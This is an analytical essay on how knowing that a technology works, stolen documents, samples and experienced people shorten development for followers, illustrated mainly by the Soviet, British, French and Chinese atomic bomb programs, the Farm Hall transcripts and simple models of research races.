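# How proof that a technology works shortens development for followers

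## What does a follower have that the first developer lacked?

After one developer (the leader) first makes a technology work, other developers (the followers) usually do the same, sometimes within months and sometimes after decades. Unlike the leader, followers start out knowing that the technology works. They may also have the leader's papers, one of the leader's machines, or people who took part in the original work. Historians have traced these advantages in nuclear weapons programs and copied aircraft, economists have traced them in industrial products, and AI developers now see them whenever a rival reproduces the abilities of a new model. How much time each advantage saves matters for judging how fast a capability will spread. It also matters for the more speculative question of how quickly a very capable AI system could develop a technology that people already have, compared with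 one that nobody has built.

The atomic bomb is a good first case because five countries built one between 1945 and 1964 and the dates are mostly public. A fission bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei. It needs fissile material, either uranium enriched in one rare form of the metal or the man-made element plutonium, and producing either takes very large plants. A thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei and is far stronger. All five countries tested a fission bomb first.

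The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, at the end of its wartime Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union followed about four years later (Shamberg, 2001, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*), on 29 August 1949 (Atomic Archive, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*). The speed surprised Washington. CIA analysts had judged mid-1953 the most probable date, and according to a later CIA account of the error, they repeated that forecast five days before the test. But the Soviet program took slightly longer than the American one when both are counted from the decision to build. Stalin signed the edict setting up a full bomb program on 20 August 1945 (State Defense Committee, 1945), four years before the test, while the Americans had needed about three years and nine months. Dennis (2013) likewise writes in *The Less Apparent Component*, an article in the CIA's journal, that the Soviets took four years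 to build their nuclear industry, slightly longer than the whole Manhattan Project.

The Soviet Union knew the bomb worked and had spies' reports on how the Americans had made it, yet it took as long to build one as the United States, which had neither advantage. Either these advantages saved little time, or the comparison doesn't show how much they saved.

### What a follower can get, and what it has to build

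At a minimum, a follower knows that the technology works, even if it has no hint of how. The benefit of this knowledge alone is called the demonstration effect. Dennis points out that anyone now struggling to build a nuclear weapon has at least one worry fewer than the Americans had, because "they know it is possible". According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, a scientific committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reported in November 1941 that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million. The figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* add up to about $1 billion for the three separation plants by the end of 1945. President Roosevelt was authorizing work on a weapon that might not be possible, based on a cost estimate that was too low by a factor of ten or more. A follower may also misjudge the cost, but it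 knows that the weapon can be built.

Documents are a second kind of help, whether the leader publishes them or a spy steals them. They carry explicit knowledge, which people can write down, store and copy without its author. In 1945 the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of its atomic bomb project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, passed secret papers to the Soviet Union.

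A follower may also obtain a physical sample that its engineers can measure and take apart. Countries sometimes promise one another such samples. Under a 1957 agreement, the Soviet Union was to give China a prototype atomic bomb and technical data, but Moscow withdrew the offer in June 1959 (Zhang 2024, *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*).

A follower may also have people who have done the work before. They bring tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that come from doing the work and that documents do not fully convey. Two followers drew on Fuchs, but Dennis notes that Britain had him in person, while the Soviet Union had only what he had put on paper. France also had experienced people. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert S. Norris's Interview* (2018), Norris, the biographer of the Manhattan Project's director, General Leslie Groves, says that French scientists who had joined the wartime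 work in North America went home against Groves's wishes and became a foundation of the French program.

None of these four factors supplies the uranium, the factories or the electricity. This fifth factor, materials and plants, was by far the largest cost of the first bomb project. Of the $1,890 million that the United States had spent by the end of 1945, Brookings lists $1,188 million for Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, and $390 million for Hanford, the Washington State site that made plutonium. Together, these two sites accounted for about 84 percent of the spending. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, cost $74 million, or about 4 percent. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who does a similar calculation on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, complains that popular accounts still focus mostly on Los Alamos.

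*German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) describes the Soviet effort in 1945 as still "in the cradle". It had a single atomic laboratory with fewer than 100 staff, and a good deal of untested intelligence on the American bomb. Soviet workers had made their first kilogram of uranium metal only in the autumn of 1944. The following spring, a search team came away from four weeks in Vienna with nearly 340 kilograms. A leader can also make materials harder for followers to get. Wellerstein writes in *Nuclear Proliferation* that Manhattan Project officials, with the Soviet Union in mind, tried to secure the rights to all the significant uranium deposits then known.

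Here is one way in which large savings can fail to show up in the dates. Suppose that designing the bomb takes D years, that building the plants and running them until they have made enough material takes P years, and that both go on side by side. The bomb is ready after whichever is longer. If P is four years and D is three, a spy who cuts D to one year has saved a lot of work and has not moved the test forward by a day. Real programs are less tidy, because stolen drawings and experienced engineers can shorten P as well, and a program that knows its design early can avoid building the wrong plants. But there is some evidence that material set the pace even for the Americans. They never tested their uranium bomb before using it, and Dennis's explanation is that they could not have produced enough enriched uranium for another one before January 1946. (The cost figures alone do not show this.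 A plant can be very expensive and still go up quickly.)

### Two ways to count the time

Two measures of speed are in common use and they answer different questions. The lag is the time between the leader's first success and the follower's. Development time is the time between a developer's own decision to build and its first success. The lag therefore has two parts, the time that a follower waits before deciding and its development time:

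lag = (date of the follower's decision − date of the leader's success) + development time

The Soviet Union decided to build a bomb about a month after the American test, so its lag and its development time are nearly the same. China decided nine and a half years after the test and then worked for nine years and nine months, which gives a lag of more than nineteen years. At least half of the difference between the two countries' lags is time in which China had no program, so comparing lags alone would wrongly suggest that the bomb took China almost five times as long to develop.

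Measuring development time leaves out the years a country waited before starting, but it requires a starting date, and governments seldom decide to build a bomb in a single step. Roosevelt's approval of 9 October 1941 covered only research and development. He told Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and to come back before going into production. Roosevelt's handwritten go-ahead is dated 19 January 1942. Jo and Gartzke (2006) compiled a data set that political scientists use to study why countries build the bomb. Their *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* starts each declared nuclear power's program when its highest decision maker authorized one. That rule gives January 1942 for the United States, December 1954 for France, and February 1943 for the Soviet Union, when Stalin's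 wartime cabinet first resolved to work on a bomb. It gives October 1941 for Britain, which had its own wartime project before it joined the American one. The more usual British date is January 1947, when a small group of ministers under Clement Attlee decided to build a bomb without American help.

The table's start date for each country is the date of the decision that led most directly to its own bomb, and the last column gives another start date for comparison. Times are rounded to the nearest month.

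| Country | Decision to build | First fission test | Lag behind the United States | Development time | Development time from another start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1941 | July 1945 | none | 3 years 9 months | 3 years 6 months (January 1942) |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | 4 years | 6 years 6 months (February 1943) |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 7 years 3 months | 5 years 9 months | 11 years (October 1941) |
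| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 14 years 7 months | 5 years 2 months | under 2 years (order of 1958) |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 19 years 3 months | 9 years 9 months | 8 years 9 months (January 1956) |

By the main dates, no follower developed the weapon faster than the leader, but other starting dates can support almost any conclusion. The Soviet Union took nearly twice as long as the United States if its program is counted from 1943. France took about half as long as the United States if its program is counted from the 1958 government order that set a date for its test, but French work on the weapon had begun more than three years earlier. The alternative date for China is probably a mistake, because Jo and Gartzke's date and Zhang's are both 15 January, one year apart, and Zhang relies on China's official nuclear history. The Soviet and French dates vary because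 scholars disagree about what counts as the start of a program. Much of Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) catalogues such disagreements.

For the Soviet Union, 1945 is a better starting date than 1943 because hardly anyone was building anything in the two years between. The Nuclear Museum counts about twenty physicists in the wartime program. According to the Wilson Center, the all-out effort began only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that the weapon worked.

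But counting from the later date can miss part of the demonstration effect. Stalin signed his edict two weeks after Hiroshima. If news of the bomb turned a small laboratory into a national priority, development time measured from the edict leaves that effect out. Counting from the decision also leaves out the early American effort to win support. Dennis describes physicists who could not interest the armed services in fission, a government Uranium Committee that achieved little, and three successive National Academy of Sciences committees that Bush needed before he could go back to Roosevelt. A follower can skip most of that persuading, but a measure that begins with the decision doesn't include the time saved.

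### The missing comparison

To work out how much time the help saved, we would need to know how long the same country would have taken without it. We know only how long it actually took. Comparing the Soviet four years with the American three years and nine months assumes that the Soviets would have taken as long as the Americans without help, and there is little reason to think the two times are close.

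The United States and the Soviet Union differed in nearly everything that affects speed. The United States was rich, and no army had fought over its factories. The Soviet Union was poorer, and the German invasion had wrecked much of its industrial west. It was also short of uranium, and Stalin's edict called for geological surveys at home and the use of deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and elsewhere. But the Soviet project had the advantage of high priority. The same edict ordered construction to be funded through the State Bank, exempted the new bomb directorate from the usual registration of staff, and forbade outside bodies even to ask about its work. The United States also had help, since Bush based his argument to Roosevelt on the findings of a British study, the MAUD Report. The Soviet Union matched the American time despite its poverty and war damage. Knowing that the bomb worked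 and having Fuchs's papers may have helped it a great deal, but so may spending without limit.

People at the time tried to guess T₀. In 1946 the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, as reported in Time's *World War III Preview*, thought that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stolen secrets. If that was right for the Soviet Union, espionage saved it about a year. The CIA's estimate of mid-1953 would make the saving nearly four years. Neither figure deserves much trust. Seitz and Bethe gave one number for a whole class of countries and were arguing that the American monopoly could not last. The CIA's analysts started in 1946 with a range of 1950 to 1953, and their later estimates were more exact but less accurate, so the gap between their date and the real one reflects their mistakes as well as any help from spies.

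Comparing more countries is of limited help because the table contains only successes, so its averages make following look easier than it was. Bleek counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons program, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Jo and Gartzke date the Swedish program from 1946 to 1969. Sweden knew from the start that a bomb was possible, but it ended the program without one.

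Knowing that an atomic bomb works is the hardest of these gains to isolate, because every government has known it since August 1945. No later program can therefore serve as a comparison. Jo and Gartzke list four programs besides the American one that began without this knowledge, all during the war, in Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. The Soviet program is the most useful comparison. Its leaders were well informed about the Manhattan Project through their spies, but according to Carnegie Corporation (1995), which draws on the historian David Holloway's research, they still felt no urgency to speed up the work on the eve of the first American test.

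## How does knowing that something is possible shorten the search for it?

The simplest effect a leader's success can have is to make others start, or put far more money and people into work they had been doing slowly, as the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima. A follower may also be able to drop routes, meaning candidate technical approaches to the same goal, because it learns which ones the leader tried and abandoned. It may be able to skip steps on the remaining route too, because the leader has already found the right process or order of work.

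Proof that a technology works only prompts followers to start, though people often credit it with all the time saved. An explosion over a city doesn't show an engineer which methods failed during the bomb's development. To learn that, the engineer needs documents, a sample or somebody who was present.

### A search with five routes

An example with invented numbers shows how different these savings are. Suppose a technology is worth 100 to a developer, who has five possible routes to it and tests them one at a time. Each test costs 15 and takes two years, and a successful test delivers the technology. There is a 50 percent chance that exactly one route works, with all five equally likely to be the one, and a 50 percent chance that none does.

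A developer with no proof would keep testing until something works or the routes run out. If one route works, it is equally likely to turn up on any test from the first to the fifth, so the average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3 tests. If no route works, the developer pays for all five. The overall average is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4 tests, which cost 60, while the expected gain is 0.5 × 100 = 50. Planning to give up earlier doesn't help, since a single test costs 15 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 100, and every later stopping point also loses money on average. So nobody starts, and if one of the routes does work, it goes undiscovered.

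Now suppose that another developer succeeds, perhaps a government at war for which the technology was worth far more than 100, and that everyone else learns only that it succeeded. This rules out the case in which all five routes fail. A follower can now expect to run three tests, at a total cost of 45, for a certain gain of 100, so it starts, and it takes six years on average. If it also knows which route works, it needs only one test, which costs 15 and takes two years. The table adds two cases in between, one in which the follower learns that two particular routes fail and one in which it also gets documents that cover half of the work on the right route.

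| What the follower knows | Average cost | Expected gain | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that there is a 50% chance | 60 | 50 | does not start |
| One route works | 45 | 100 | 6 years |
| One route works, and two particular routes fail | 30 | 100 | 4 years |
| Which route works | 15 | 100 | 2 years |
| Which route works, and half of the work on it | 7.5 | 100 | 1 year |

The bare proof did not save this developer a measurable number of years, because without it the developer would never have searched. For a developer that would have searched anyway, the proof saves no time. For example, a developer that puts the chance at 60 percent instead of 50 has an expected cost of 57 and an expected gain of 60, so it starts without any proof. If a route works, it finds that route after three tests on average, or six years. The search would have taken just as long with the proof,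 which would only have spared the developer some worry.

Proof alone can speed up a developer already at work in one case, when it justifies a bigger budget. A developer can test all five routes at once, for 75, and finish in two years. That is a bad bet without proof, even for the optimist, but with proof, spending 75 guarantees a return of 100. Testing the routes one at a time still costs 30 less on average, but a developer that fears a rival, such as a government in a hurry, may gladly pay the extra 30 to save four years. Fear of a rival can justify a bigger budget even without proof. As Dennis notes, the Americans paid for several ways of making bomb material at once because they believed they were racing the Germans, though the Germans were not competing.

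The value of knowing which route works depends on how many routes there are and how many of them work. With n routes, k of which work, a developer testing at random needs (n + 1) / (k + 1) tests on average to find the first good one. If one of five routes works, the average is three tests. If two of the five work, it falls to two, and a spy who names a good route saves only one test. If one of twenty works, the average is ten and a half tests, or 21 years at two years per test, almost all spent on dead ends. Proof alone that the technology works helps least in this last case, since it may persuade a follower to begin a search that takes decades.

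Real routes aren't this tidy. Some half work, and a failure on one often teaches something about another.

### When the leader is also a rival

In the example, the technology is still worth 100 to the follower after someone else has it. Often it is worth less, and economists who study research races have tried to work out how a rival's success affects a competitor's effort. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modeled firms that don't know how hard their project is. The hazard rate is the chance that an unfinished project succeeds in the next short stretch of time, so a high rate means an easy project. When a rival passes an intermediate stage, a firm's chance of winning falls, which discourages it. But the rival's success also suggests that the project may be easier than the firm had thought, which shortens the time it expects to need. Choi points out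 that earlier models left out this encouraging effect. Whether the firm ends up more or less keen to pursue the project depends on which effect is larger.

A rival's success can shorten a firm's forecast without shortening the work. Suppose a firm thinks a project is equally likely to be easy, taking two years on average, or hard, taking twenty. It expects to need eleven years. Then a rival facing the same difficulty succeeds almost at once, which is ten times as likely if the project is easy as if it is hard. The odds that the project is easy rise from even to ten to one, and the expected time drops to about 3.6 years. But the project will still take the firm about two years if it is easy and about twenty if it is hard. The firm therefore finishes sooner only if the new forecast leads it to start, stay in the race or spend more.

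Firms may give up on a search when they see no success. *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that are unsure how easy an innovation is. As time passes without one, they become more pessimistic, cut their research and may quit. A rival's success would have been evidence against giving up. The five-route search differs slightly because the developer can rule routes out. After four failures, the chance that any route works has fallen from one in two to one in six, but all of that remaining chance is on the last route. Testing it is worth 16.7 and costs 15, so a developer that had somehow got this far would continue.

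Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) study a game in which many agents invest in a technology that may not work at all. Each agent sees the others' results after a delay, and so learns from failures that others paid for. The game ends with the first success, so it describes the wait for a leader but not what followers do.

If success encourages rivals, a developer has a reason to keep quiet about it. Moscarini and Squintani (2010) observe that research gives a firm private information about whether a project is feasible, and that the firm has every reason to protect it. Choi thinks his model may also explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation. But silence can also reveal information. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, recounts that the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov guessed in 1942 that the Americans were working on a bomb because nobody was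 publishing on fission any more. This was evidence that the Americans thought a bomb was worth trying, which is much weaker than evidence that one works.

A rival's success can also discourage other firms. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows in a model that even a tiny lead can shut rivals out if they have no way to jump ahead, but that research in several stages gives them a chance to leapfrog and keeps the race competitive. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) lets firms build up knowledge and finds that, under some conditions, the firm that is behind works to catch up.

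In the five-route example, a follower that knows only that one route works expects to spend 45 finding it, so it starts only if coming second is worth more than that. If the leader holds a patent and second place is worth 40, the follower doesn't start, even though it knows the technology works. If it also learns which route works, its expected cost falls to 15 and following is worthwhile again. Coming second probably does little to discourage a government from building a bomb, because another government's bomb doesn't stop it from using its own, and may make it want one more.

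### The news reaches Farm Hall

There is seldom a record of when developers learned that something works and what they said next, but there is one for ten German scientists. From 3 July 1945 the Allies held them at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, where British agents listened through hidden microphones. They included Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of Germany's wartime uranium project, and Otto Hahn, the chemist whose work had led to the discovery of fission. On Wellerstein's reading of the evidence, most of them knew almost nothing about the American project and thought their own work was ahead, although some said too little to judge. The news of Hiroshima on 6 August was therefore a real surprise.

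The German physicists had not doubted that a bomb was possible in principle. Gottstein (2016), who worked under Heisenberg after the war and writes in his defense, reports in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* that by 1941 Heisenberg thought a bomb could be made from either separated uranium or plutonium, but only after many years of work. Heisenberg considered this beyond Germany's means in wartime and probably beyond its enemies' means as well. In June 1942 the researchers told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that with the resources at hand they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb, according to the introduction to GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, part of an online collection of German historical documents. The government then gave up the idea of a bomb.

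The forecast of three to five years was quite good, since the Americans took three years and nine months, but the Germans misjudged what their enemies could manage. "Possible" can mean that the laws of nature allow a thing, or that somebody can do it with the money, people and time that a country can spare. Heisenberg had accepted for years that the laws of nature allowed an atomic bomb, and Hiroshima proved that a country could build one with the resources it could spare.

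Proof that a technology works can't help a follower who thinks it is a bluff, and Heisenberg didn't believe the news of the atomic bomb at first. Major T. H. Rittner, the British officer in charge, told Hahn shortly before dinner that the BBC had announced the bomb, and Hahn told the others. Heisenberg asked whether the report had mentioned uranium. Nobody had heard the word, and he suggested that some dilettante had bluffed the American authorities. He had received an earlier hint about a year before, when a German official asked him whether the Americans might drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. By one of his own accounts he said no with complete conviction, but by another he said it was absolutely possible. The BBC's official announcement at nine o'clock convinced everyone in the group.

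Late that evening Heisenberg explained privately to Hahn how the bomb must work. Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), find that he clearly understood the difference between a reactor and a bomb, but did not seem to know how to set up the calculation of how much uranium-235 a bomb needs. He admitted to Hahn that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed that anyone could get the material pure. He worked it out over the next week, and on 14 August he gave the other scientists a lecture outlining a proper calculation.

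Here the starting effect appears in one man's work over one week. Heisenberg had skipped the problem because he thought the material was unobtainable, and the news removed that reason. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the American bomb, judged that Heisenberg lacked critical information and "could have derived the information if he had tried", as quoted in the biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*. In *The German Uranium Project*, Bethe (2000) took this lack of information as a sign that Heisenberg had not worked on bombs during the war.

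The week would be worthless as evidence if Heisenberg had known better all along, as Carl Meyer and Günter Schwarz think. Gottstein reports their hypothesis that he gave Hahn an outdated figure at dinner because he still hoped to bargain with the Allies over German knowledge and did not want to reveal what he knew. But that motive applies only to the hours before nine o'clock, while he doubted that the bomb was real, and he gave Hahn the faulty explanation after that. Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to suppose that he was hiding a deeper understanding. Gottstein thinks it more likely that Heisenberg had never calculated the amount precisely and, after three years on reactors and other physics, no longer remembered his rough wartime estimates. If so, some of his progress in August came from memory, and a physicist starting from scratch would have needed longer than a week.

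The news also helped the Germans choose among routes, because it included the scale of the Allied effort. By dinner Heisenberg had heard that the Allies had spent £500 million, and after the official announcement he was talking of 180,000 workers. The chemist Paul Harteck inferred from the size of the effort how the Americans had probably separated their uranium, and Bernstein and Cassidy judge that he was on the right track.

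The news also misled the German scientists. Hahn gathered that the Americans had made the explosive before they had a reactor. The next morning Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague of Heisenberg's, read in a newspaper that the Allies could not control the energy. He concluded that they had no reactor and that the German work on one was still valuable. But a group under Enrico Fermi in Chicago had achieved a chain reaction in December 1942, and the reactors at Hanford had been making plutonium for the American program. A follower that trusted Hahn's and Weizsäcker's reading would have dropped the reactor route to a bomb, which worked.

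The transcripts are incomplete. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) reports that the British kept only the passages that interested them, mostly in English translation, and reused the recording disks. Writers with opposite views of Heisenberg have all found support in the transcripts, but they disagree mostly about whether he wanted a bomb. For the demonstration effect, it matters only that his account on 14 August was much better than the one on 6 August. Gottstein agrees with Bernstein and Cassidy on this, though they disagree about much else.

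Heisenberg's progress that week was theoretical. Germany had never had a method of enriching uranium or achieved a chain reaction, according to the Nuclear Museum, and a news bulletin could not supply either. The men at Farm Hall also speculated about whether the Soviet Union would follow. Heisenberg told Hahn that the Russians had good physicists who could do it too, and that the whole difficulty was separating the uranium. Weizsäcker and another colleague, Karl Wirtz, thought the Russians would need at least ten years, but they needed four.

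## How much time did espionage save the Soviet atomic bomb program?

When Weizsäcker and Wirtz predicted in August 1945 that the Russians would need at least ten years to build a bomb, they did not know that agents in Britain and North America had been sending Moscow secret papers on it for almost four years. Most estimates of the time this saved are one to two years. Nobody can measure it, but the order of events in the Soviet program shows where stolen papers could have saved time and where they could not.

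### Four years of secrets, 1941 to 1945

Soviet physicists knew without help from spies that a bomb was conceivable. Between 1939 and 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out conditions for a nuclear chain reaction, and in one unpublished paper they estimated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235. The historian David Holloway said in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that they relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, had published in 1940. That paper was also the basis of Peierls's secret work for the British. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped most Soviet research on fission.

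The secrets began to arrive that autumn, including the findings of the MAUD Report, the British study that judged a bomb feasible within a few years. According to the US Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI), the source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official who knew of the MAUD discussions, although Cairncross denied it in 1993. The Soviet government did nothing with the report. The German army was closing in on Moscow, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police and its foreign intelligence, thought the material from the British spies was too good and might be a trap. A KGB officer quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) recalled that Beria suspected the enemy of luring the Soviet Union into huge spending on work with no future. *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* (Zhang Guangxiang,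 2023), a study based on published Soviet archives, gives a different motive. When an aide proposed a committee of scientists to assess the British reports, Beria shelved the idea because he feared it could cause a quarrel with Britain.

*David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book, credits Beria with starting the atomic espionage and with first alerting Stalin, in early 1942. The dates Zhang Guangxiang gives make this less impressive. Beria had a report for Stalin ready in March 1942 but sent it only on 6 October. Stalin had already signed an order to resume work on uranium on 28 September, at the urging of other officials, one of whom had seen a captured German officer's notebook with calculations for a bomb.

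Without espionage, Soviet scientists would have advised against the project. In 1942 military intelligence asked the Academy of Sciences whether anyone could use atomic energy in the war, and the Academy answered that it had no information on foreign work and thought such use unlikely. Even after Stalin's order, progress was slow. Igor Kurchatov, whom Stalin's wartime cabinet put in charge in early 1943, had trouble finding staff during the war and doubted that he should be doing this work.

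The spies, meanwhile, supplied more and more information. Fuchs had offered to spy in late 1941 and reported first on British research. After he moved to Los Alamos in 1944, he passed on data about plutonium that Soviet physicists could not have measured because they had no samples, and in June 1945 he supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old physicist at the same laboratory, sent a less detailed account that confirmed much of what Fuchs supplied. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, reported from the workshops, and Allan Nunn May passed on what he had learned in Canada and Chicago. A physicist known only by the codename MAR moved to the Hanford plutonium works in 1943. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes had identified Oscar Seborer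 as another spy in the project but were still waiting for files that would show what he had worked on.

Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not know about one another's spying, according to OSTI's history. Matching reports from independent sources are hard to fake, so by 1945 Beria had fairly good grounds for believing theirs.

### What Kurchatov did with the papers

Kurchatov first saw the intelligence in late 1942. He judged that very good physicists had written the British report and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. The stolen papers thus gave a few people a weak version of the demonstration effect almost three years before Hiroshima.

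The intelligence also changed which routes the Soviet program pursued. Before the war Soviet physicists had settled on one type of reactor, a plant that sustains a controlled chain reaction. By July 1943 Kurchatov had listed six technically feasible reactors and bombs, and according to Zhang Guangxiang the intelligence led him to give priority to two types his colleagues had earlier passed over. One was the type that later made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. Espionage also showed the program that plutonium was a practical route. At the end of 1942 agents reported that the Americans were working on it, which meant that a country could make a bomb without enriching uranium.

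Kurchatov could also seek specific information from Los Alamos by sending intelligence officers lists of questions, which they passed to their agents. In a letter to Mikhail Pervukhin, the official who oversaw the work, he wrote that the intelligence material let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

But Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his scientists where his information came from. He suggested promising lines of research at meetings and let the physicists do the work themselves. Many of them supposed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a great reputation for intuition. Khariton, who led the bomb design, saw some of the papers. Peierls notes in his 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books that Khariton and his colleagues still had to check everything because they couldn't be sure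 Fuchs was completely reliable.

Wellerstein (2015) writes in *Why spy?* that it is hard to say how much time the spies saved because the Soviets redid all of the work independently. Espionage still saved time, because a physicist who has been told a result can confirm it with one experiment but might have needed many to find it. According to Zhang Guangxiang, details of British and American work on enriching uranium let Soviet laboratories skip the early experimental stages.

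### Two weeks after Hiroshima

In May 1945, after Germany's defeat and as the best of the stolen papers were arriving, Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin to expand the project. They wanted another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet effort involved about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945, and he describes the expansion they requested as still essentially laboratory work.

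Stalin probably had warning of the American test. Agents had reported that it would take place on 10 July, six days before the actual date, and had estimated the bomb's power. According to the Nuclear Museum, when President Truman told Stalin at the Potsdam conference that the United States had a new weapon, Stalin told his advisers that the Americans wanted to "raise the price" and that Kurchatov must hurry. The crash program began only with the edict of 20 August, which set up a special committee of nine under Beria and a directorate to build and run the plants. Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were the only scientists on the committee. Internal papers called the bomb "Problem Number One". Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like," and in January 1946 told him to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense.

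By 1951 the program employed more than 600,000 people, according to official figures that Holloway cites. About half of them prospected for or mined uranium, over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made the bomb materials.

After four years of espionage the Soviet program was still a laboratory, and Stalin ordered its expansion into an industry within two weeks of Hiroshima. Fear explains part of the change, since he expected the Americans to use their monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. A successful American test in secret might have moved him less than the destruction of a city did. The end of the war in Europe had also freed men and factories, but that had already happened when Kurchatov and Beria asked for their 400 men. If Stalin had gone on thinking that the bomb might be a trap or a waste, Fuchs's papers would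 have saved time only for a program too small to build one.

Proof that the bomb worked also made the stolen secrets more useful. An unproven bomb design is one more thing to test, but the bomb Fuchs described was tested successfully in July 1945. The gains from the proof and the secrets can't simply be added together, because each made the other more useful.

### The Smyth Report

The American government itself published some of what followers learned in August 1945. A few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army released about a thousand copies of the Smyth Report, by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, and Princeton University Press soon published a wider edition. Smyth described the project in general terms and left out the details. Critics objected at the time that followers most needed this general account, since anyone who started building a bomb would work out the details.

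The Soviets quickly translated the Smyth Report, and the state publishing house for railway transport published it in 1946 as *Atomnaia energiia dlia voennykh tselei* ("Atomic Energy for Military Purposes"). The American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the texts in 1948 and found that the translators had read the original very closely. They named the Princeton edition as their main source but included, word for word, a sentence from the Army's first edition that the Princeton edition omitted. Wellerstein describes this in an article that the Russian blogger voiks reposted in *Солженицын и «Отчет Смита»*.

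Peierls thinks that Soviet scientists used both the secret reports and public ones such as Smyth's to decide among the possible routes. Kurchatov could let anyone on the project read Smyth's report, unlike the secret ones. Any estimate of the time the spies saved has to compare the real program with one that had no spies but still had Hiroshima and a translated copy of Smyth's report. In that comparison, the spies get credit for the details and for whatever Kurchatov's laboratory had done with their hints before August 1945, but not for revealing after that date that plutonium works or which broad routes the Americans had taken.

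### Uranium, reactors and plutonium

Spies could not supply the Soviet Union with useful amounts of uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would get its ore. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that General Groves had secured control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium. High-grade Western ore was at least half uranium, while the ore the Soviets used often contained 1 or 2 percent (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

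The Soviet Union took uranium where it could. In May 1945, Khariton and his fellow physicist Isaak Kikoin went on a mission to Germany and found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton later said that, according to Kurchatov, this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. (The Americans had meanwhile removed about a thousand tons from an area that was about to become part of the Soviet zone.) In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, also in the Soviet zone, and most of the early program's uranium came from Eastern Europe. Prisoners mined more in Central Asia.

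If Kurchatov was right, one lucky find in Germany saved about a year on the first reactor, roughly what the lower estimates say the whole spy network saved on the bomb. We have his judgment at third hand, and saving a year on an experimental reactor may not have saved a year on the bomb, but his account suggests that the program depended heavily on material.

Splitting the American and Soviet programs at their first chain reaction also shows this dependence.

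| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | October 1941 | August 1945 |
| First reactor running | December 1942 | December 1946 |
| First bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| From decision to first reactor | 14 months | 16 months |
| From first reactor to bomb | 31 months | 32 months |

Moscow had Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb before either Soviet stage began, but neither stage went faster than its American counterpart. Part of the second stage was spent on construction. Prisoners put up the building for the first large plutonium reactor, near Chelyabinsk, and the reactor started in June 1948, fourteen months before the test. Problems then forced engineers to shut it down for a time, and they also had to build a separate plant to extract the plutonium. The uranium enrichment plants were even further behind. Holloway says that the first Soviet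 bomb would have been a uranium one if enriched uranium had been available in time.

Espionage may still have saved time on the plants, since a poorer country with bad ore and a ruined industry might have been expected to take much longer than the Americans over both stages. Zhang Guangxiang concludes that intelligence on working American reactors greatly shortened the building of the Soviet ones, and notes that crews assembled the first production reactor in six months. Soviet agents had obtained drawings, test records and production instructions from companies that worked on the Chicago reactor. Another explanation for the speed, from Gordin, is that Stalin could force an impoverished population to pay for the bomb in a way that American forecasters hadn't considered.

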